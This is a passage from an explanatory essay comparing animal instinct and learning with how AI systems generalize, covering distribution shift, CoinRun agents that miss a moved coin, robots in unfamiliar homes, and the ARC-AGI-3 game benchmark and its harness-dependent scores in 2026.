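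Pretraining can pass on far more information than evolution can. The human genome holds less than a gigabyte. GPT-3.5, the model behind the early free version of ChatGPT, reportedly had 175 billion weights. At two bytes each, that is 350 gigabytes, more than 400 times as much, and every copy of the model receives all of it. A model can therefore be deployed with facts already stored in its weights that no animal could inherit, such as the capital of Peru.

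Pretraining isn't much like a lifetime of learning either. A cub chooses where to look and finds out what happens when it pounces, whereas a language model gets text in an order it didn't choose and can't affect. The nearest human equivalent may be culture. The people who wrote the text had learned much of what they knew from others, so a model starts with the kind of accumulated knowledge that Franklin's sailors lacked about the Arctic, but without the bodily skills that those sailors had and never thought to write down.

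Pandey and colleagues instead see evolution and learning as versions of one process. Both start with a lot of variation, in genes or in connections, and keep what works, and neither requires knowing why it works. If they are right, whether pretraining is more like evolution or learning matters less than what data it fits. This view fits the chicks and the networks well, since built-in structure and training could each supply part of the same ability.

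Training robots in simulation comes closest to doing what evolution does for animals. A real robot can walk from its first step because thousands of simulated versions fell and training corrected their mistakes, much as a foal benefits from its ancestors' failures. The robot's skill still comes from learning, though, and unlike in evolution, whatever one copy learns can be transferred directly to all the others.

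Once the foal is on its feet, it has an advantage over a robot with a frozen network because it keeps learning from the slopes and puddles it crosses. Within weeks it is running with the herd. The robot can adjust its next step to what it has just sensed, but it won't get better at crossing the same puddle unless someone trains it again.

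## Does learned competence carry over to new environments in machines?

A walking robot with a frozen network can use only the competence it starts with, much like a newly hatched turtle. The lion argument holds that instinct is useless outside the environment that shaped it. If that is right, the same might be true of whatever a machine learned before it was deployed.

### What distribution shift does

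Engineers usually train a network by reducing its average error over a set of examples:

average error = (error on example 1 + ... + error on example n) ÷ n.

A low average error is good evidence that the network will do well on new cases from the same source, but much weaker evidence that it will do well on cases from other sources. Any difference between the two sources is called a distribution shift. Some shifts change only how things look, as when a robot that learned in white kitchens enters a dark one. Others change what a cue means, as happens to animals in evolutionary traps. Changes in meaning can be harder to detect because every input may look familiar.

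An example with invented numbers shows why training can produce such a trap. Suppose that a network learns to tell cows from camels in photographs. The animal's shape gives the right answer 95% of the time, in both training photographs and new ones. The background, grass or sand, gives the right answer in 98% of the training photographs. A network that can use only one of these cues will make fewer training errors with the background, so training favours the background. If half the animals in the next set of photographs are standing on the ground typical of the other animal, the network's accuracy falls to 50%, while shape would still have given 95%. The training worked properly, in that it found the best cue available in the training photographs, much as selection did for the beetle that courts bottles.

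### Coping and learning

A machine can succeed in a new environment because its existing behavior still works there, or because it learns how the environment works and adapts its behavior. We can't distinguish these from a single score, but checking whether performance improves over time helps. The captive lions, for example, stopped needing carcasses after two months.

A network with frozen weights can still improve within a session if it has a memory. A language model's output depends on the text of the session so far, called its *context*. If the model presses a button and a door opens, the record of this can affect its next choice. In 2023 a team at DeepMind described AdA, an agent trained on an enormous variety of simulated tasks with several attempts at each. On new tasks, it explored in the early attempts and used what it found in the later ones.

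Whether this counts as learning under the definition used here depends on how long the change lasts. A model that works out a game but loses what it worked out when the session ends has learned the game only briefly, and it must start again next time unless someone has saved its notes.

### Game-playing agents on new levels

For years, researchers commonly tested game-playing agents on the same games they had trained on, so a high score could come from memorising a good route. In 2018 Karl Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI built CoinRun, a game in which the agent runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. A computer can generate any number of levels for it, so they trained agents on a fixed set of levels and tested them on others. Agents trained on only a few levels did far better on those than on new ones, and some of the gap remained even after training on 16,000 levels. In a later set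 of 16 games, agents sometimes needed as many as 10,000 training levels before they did about as well on new levels as on familiar ones.

These networks were small and are now dated, but a follow-up experiment from 2022 is still instructive. In the original game, the coin was always at the far end of the level. Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained agents that way, then put the coin somewhere else. The agents' skill carried over to levels they had never seen, where they still jumped the pits and dodged the enemies, but they often ran straight past the coin to the end wall. During training, reaching the coin and reaching the end had earned the same reward, so the agents had no way to learn which one mattered. Moving the coin in a small share of the training levels made the mistake much less common.

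### Robots in unfamiliar homes

Generalising is harder in a kitchen than in a computer game, because a robot must also cope with real drawers and spills. In April 2025 the company Physical Intelligence tested a vision-language-action model called π0.5 in homes that were not in its training data. The robot's jobs included putting dishes in the sink and clothes in a basket, and some jobs took 10 to 15 minutes.

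The company had about 400 hours of recordings from mobile robots working in around 100 homes. It added much more data from other sources, including recordings of other kinds of robot and captioned images from the web. To find out how much variety mattered, it trained versions on between 3 and 104 locations. Performance in unfamiliar homes generally rose with the number of locations. On these jobs, the version trained on 104 locations did about as well as one trained on data from the test homes themselves.

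But the robot coped with the kitchen without learning from it. Its policy was fixed, so a second week there would not have improved its performance. It had trouble with unfamiliar drawer handles, and its arm sometimes blocked its view of the spill it was meant to wipe. At times it also opened and closed the same drawer several times while putting things away, a little like Fabre's wasp, which inspected her burrow again each time he moved her cricket.

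A successor from November 2025, π\*0.6, did learn from its own work. Robots attempted a job, people stepped in to correct them, and engineers retrained the model to favour the actions that had led to success. According to the company, this roughly halved the failure rate on some of the hardest tasks, including making espresso and folding laundry. The model improved only when people retrained it, not while the robot was working. The developer took these measurements itself, in a small number of places.

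### Giving machines the tests that animals take

Researchers built the *Animal-AI environment*, a simulated arena, to test machines on tasks from animal cognition research. In it, an agent looks for food among walls, ramps and boxes. In one kind of task, food rolls out of sight behind a wall, and the agent has to look for it there. Marta Halina, who criticised the "Standard View" of animal intelligence, helped organise a competition in the arena in 2019. Entrants could train their agents with the objects used in the 900 tests, but they didn't see the tests in advance.

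Konstantinos Voudouris and colleagues later gave a selection of the tests to 52 children aged 6 to 10. The children and the agents did about equally well at simple navigation, and both were poor at using tools, but the children were much better at taking detours and keeping track of hidden food. The agents could move around competently and still fail once the food went out of sight, so judging them by their movements would overestimate what they had learned in training.

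In 2024 Matteo Mecattaf and colleagues put language models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, in the arena. The models received pictures of the scene and wrote commands for moving and turning. They completed some of the tasks without extra training, but the children did better. Those models are more than two years old, so the result is a poor guide to what the best models of late 2026 would do.

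### A game with no instructions

The ARC puzzles Chollet uses to test his idea of intelligence were originally still pictures. In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded, released a set of games instead. The foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes their design. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or what counts as winning, so the player must find out by acting. Later levels combine rules from earlier ones. The games wait for each move, so the quick reactions a lion depends on give no advantage.

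The designers tried to make prior knowledge useless. The games contain no words, numbers or recognisable pictures, and assume only basic ideas, such as that objects persist and can collide. The designers considered two games probably too alike if one program could solve both and was at most half as long as two separate solutions combined. Official scores come from private games, which are deliberately unlike the 25 public ones.

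A level's score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with a good human tester:

level score = (human actions ÷ player's actions)²,

with a cap for unusually fast solutions. A model that takes twice as many actions as the human gets 25%. Later levels count for more, so in a game with five scored levels, finishing only the first at human speed earns 1/15 of the total, or 6.7%.

The foundation calls the games 100% solvable by humans, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. But OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

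When ARC-AGI-3 was released, the best AI model scored 0.50%. It could have earned this by finishing only the first level, at human speed, in about one game out of 13. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% and 0.18% for two newer models. Scores then rose very quickly. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) records the jump in late July, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the September results.

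| Date in 2026 | Model | Harness | Score on private games |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Standard | 0.50% |
| Early July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | 7.8% |
| Late July | Claude Opus 5 | Standard | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider adapter | 99.9% |

### Why one model has two scores

A *harness* is the software that shows the model each frame of the game, passes on its moves, and controls what it can see of earlier turns. ARC Prize uses the same standard harness for every company's models. It keeps any notes the model chooses to write but discards the hidden reasoning behind each move. In July, OpenAI found that the harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record of the game passed 175,000 characters. GPT-5.6 Sol therefore had to work out much of the game again at every turn.

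OpenAI tried keeping the hidden reasoning and summarising old material instead of deleting it. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI had an obvious interest in this result. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that it avoids provider-specific settings to keep comparisons between models fair.

ARC Prize has since adopted both approaches. Its provider adapter harness uses the memory features that a company designed for its own model, and Astra scored its 99.9% with this harness. It scored at least 96.7% there however much reasoning ARC Prize allowed it. On the standard harness, its scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%.

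The lower figure is better for comparing models from different companies. The higher one is more informative about whether learned competence carries over to new environments, because it comes closer to the conditions for human testers, who kept their memories between moves. A lion that forgot most of each hunt as soon as it ended would also look bad at learning a new place, even if its ability to work things out were intact.

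With the provider adapter, Astra also needed less experience than people did. It took fewer actions than the median successful tester on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep needing less experience even after machines could finish the games. Astra still cost more than people, at about $340 a game in its best run, while ARC Prize paid its testers about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they finished.

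Astra's play looks like learning rather than coping. It invented a compact notation for each game and used it to record where things were and what would move them. In a separate trial, ARC Prize let it write and run its own programs. In a maze, it first wrote a program to find a route, then added others to deal with guards and moving patrols. It also compared its predictions with what happened. A fixed list of good moves would not have worked, because the right moves depended on rules that Astra had to discover.

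Other companies caught up within weeks. In ARC Prize's *Results*, the leading scores in November 2026 are 100.00% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2, 99.09% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.72% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The list doesn't include the harness used for each score. Its figure for Astra is 99.95%, which matches the provider adapter result, so the November scores shouldn't be compared with 62.7%.

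### General ability or wider training?

A rise from 0.50% to nearly 100% in six months could mean that models became much better at learning new environments, or that developers trained them on so many similar games that the private games were no longer very new to them.

ARC Prize believes that something like this happened to its two earlier sets of puzzles. A developer can have a model invent puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the reasoning that worked, millions of times. When ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3, the model's reasoning used the correct colour for each number in the puzzle data, although nobody had told it which colours the numbers stood for, so its training had evidently included the format.

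The evidence for the games is similar but weaker. The Decoder points out that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format became public, and could have trained it on similar puzzles. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games made by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 scored 43.4, statistically tied with Kimi K3 and Fable 5. If Opus 5 had become much better at exploring unfamiliar games, it would probably have had a clear lead there too. This doesn't show that Anthropic targeted the benchmark, and the result is for Opus 5, not Astra.

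Skill at ARC's static puzzles also carries over poorly to its games in some models. Inkling 2 Small, from the company Thinking Machines, scores 96.5% and 81.7% on the two older puzzle sets but 2.55% on the games, according to ARC Prize. The model may lack a general ability to explore, or it may never have practised this kind of task, and we can't tell which from the score alone.

Engineers can also supply the competence. Before the launch, a team at Duke University built a harness for three public games. In a variant of another game, the harness raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%, but in a different game the score stayed at 0%. The harness carried over to one new game and not the other, much like an instinct that works only where its cue is present.

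The public games are particularly weak evidence. Liew (2026), in *Explore Before You Solve*, claims that trivial strategies, such as repeating a single action, are enough for all 25 of them. He may be overstating this, since a random player scored zero in his own tests, but it is another reason to rely on the private games, where Astra scored 99.9%.

Those results are hard to explain by memory alone, because the private games have rules that the public ones lack. Wide training could instead have taught Astra how to explore a game by trying each key, noting what changes, guessing the aim and testing the guess. That would be a prior in Chollet's sense, so each game solved would count for less in his ratio, but it would also be a real ability that carries over. The agents in CoinRun and the robots in unfamiliar homes similarly improved in new places because their training had covered more variety.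 So "general ability" and "wider training" aren't always rival explanations, and the more important question is how far the competence extends beyond the training.

The evidence on Astra covers only puzzle games with fixed rules and a definite way to win. ARC Prize sets a similar limit and doesn't claim that Astra has human-level general intelligence. A better test would be to score a model on an unfamiliar kind of task on the day the task is released, before any developer could practise on the format. The leading models of March 2026 were tested on the games this way, and the best scored 0.50%. The harness explains little of this result, since even a tripled score would have been only 1.5%. No one can now repeat the March test with a model as capable as Astra that has had no exposure to the format.

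### Strange intelligence

AI systems make mistakes that almost no person would make, whatever their average score. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue that such a mistake doesn't prove the system never understood anything, though critics often treat it as proof.

They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and say that it is more general the wider the range of goals and environments. There are a great many of both and no neutral way to weight them, so in their view any ranking of all minds on one line requires arbitrary choices. A single absurd error might show that a machine was far below us if such a ranking existed, but without one it shows only a blind spot. Humans have blind spots too, such as optical illusions, and we don't conclude that humans lack general intelligence.

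Chilson and Schwitzgebel call human abilities "familiar intelligence" and those of AI "strange intelligence". A machine built differently from a brain should succeed and fail at different things than a person does. For example, engineers can alter a photograph in ways that no person would notice but that make a network misidentify what it shows. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite work suggesting that the network is responding consistently to real patterns in the image that people can't see.

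A server running a language model would not work in a desert without electricity, and a human would achieve very little in interstellar space. Some researchers think neither failure shows a lack of general intelligence, because every mind depends on some particular environment.

By their argument, one excellent score, even 100% on a set of puzzle games, doesn't prove general intelligence, just as one strange failure doesn't disprove it. By their definition, a system that fails in enough environments is less general, whatever the reason, so a defender can't keep excusing failures as blind spots. If one system can do everything another can and more, it is more general under any weighting. This doesn't let us rank a lion against a language model, since each can do things that the other can't.

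### What breaks, who notices, and how fast it is repaired

Counting failures leaves out what happens after them, which is where machines and instincts differ most.

| Case | What breaks | Who can notice | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turtle hatchling on a lit beach | Light no longer indicates the sea | People; the hatchling only too late | New lighting, or selection over generations |
| Lion hunting in a new place | A way of stalking no longer works | The lion, which goes hungry | More hunts, if it has food and water meanwhile |
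| CoinRun agent | The end of the level no longer indicates the coin | Researchers | Retraining on more varied levels |
| Home robot with a fixed policy | The robot can't work a strange handle | The person in the house | New recordings and retraining |
| Astra in an unfamiliar game | A guess about the rules is wrong | The model, when a prediction fails | Often a few moves, within the same session |

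The CoinRun agent's failure is the closest to the turtle's. In both, the movements still work, but a cue no longer indicates what it used to. The agent also can't correct itself, because its network is frozen and missing the coin doesn't change it. A lion that misses a zebra, by contrast, is affected by the failure because it stays hungry.

Astra is more like the lion, because it gets evidence of its mistakes and another chance to act. But ARC's games make mistakes easy to notice, because the rules never change without warning and the screen shows when a level is complete. A robot in a real kitchen may put medicine in the wrong cupboard and get no sign of the mistake.

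Copying one network to many machines also makes it faster to find and correct the network's failures. Suppose a company has 10,000 robots with the same network, and each meets one kind of faulty drawer about once in 1,000 days. About ten robots will fail every day, so the company could learn of the problem on the first day and correct all 10,000 after one round of retraining. A single animal would meet the drawer about once in three years, and other animals would benefit only if they copied what it learned.

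The same arrangement makes an unnoticed fault more dangerous. Animals of one species differ, so when their surroundings change, a few may happen to respond in a way that works. Some willow warblers, for example, inherit a different migratory direction from their neighbours. Identical networks tend to make the same mistake when given the same input, so it is unlikely that any of the 10,000 robots will happen to differ from the rest and respond correctly.
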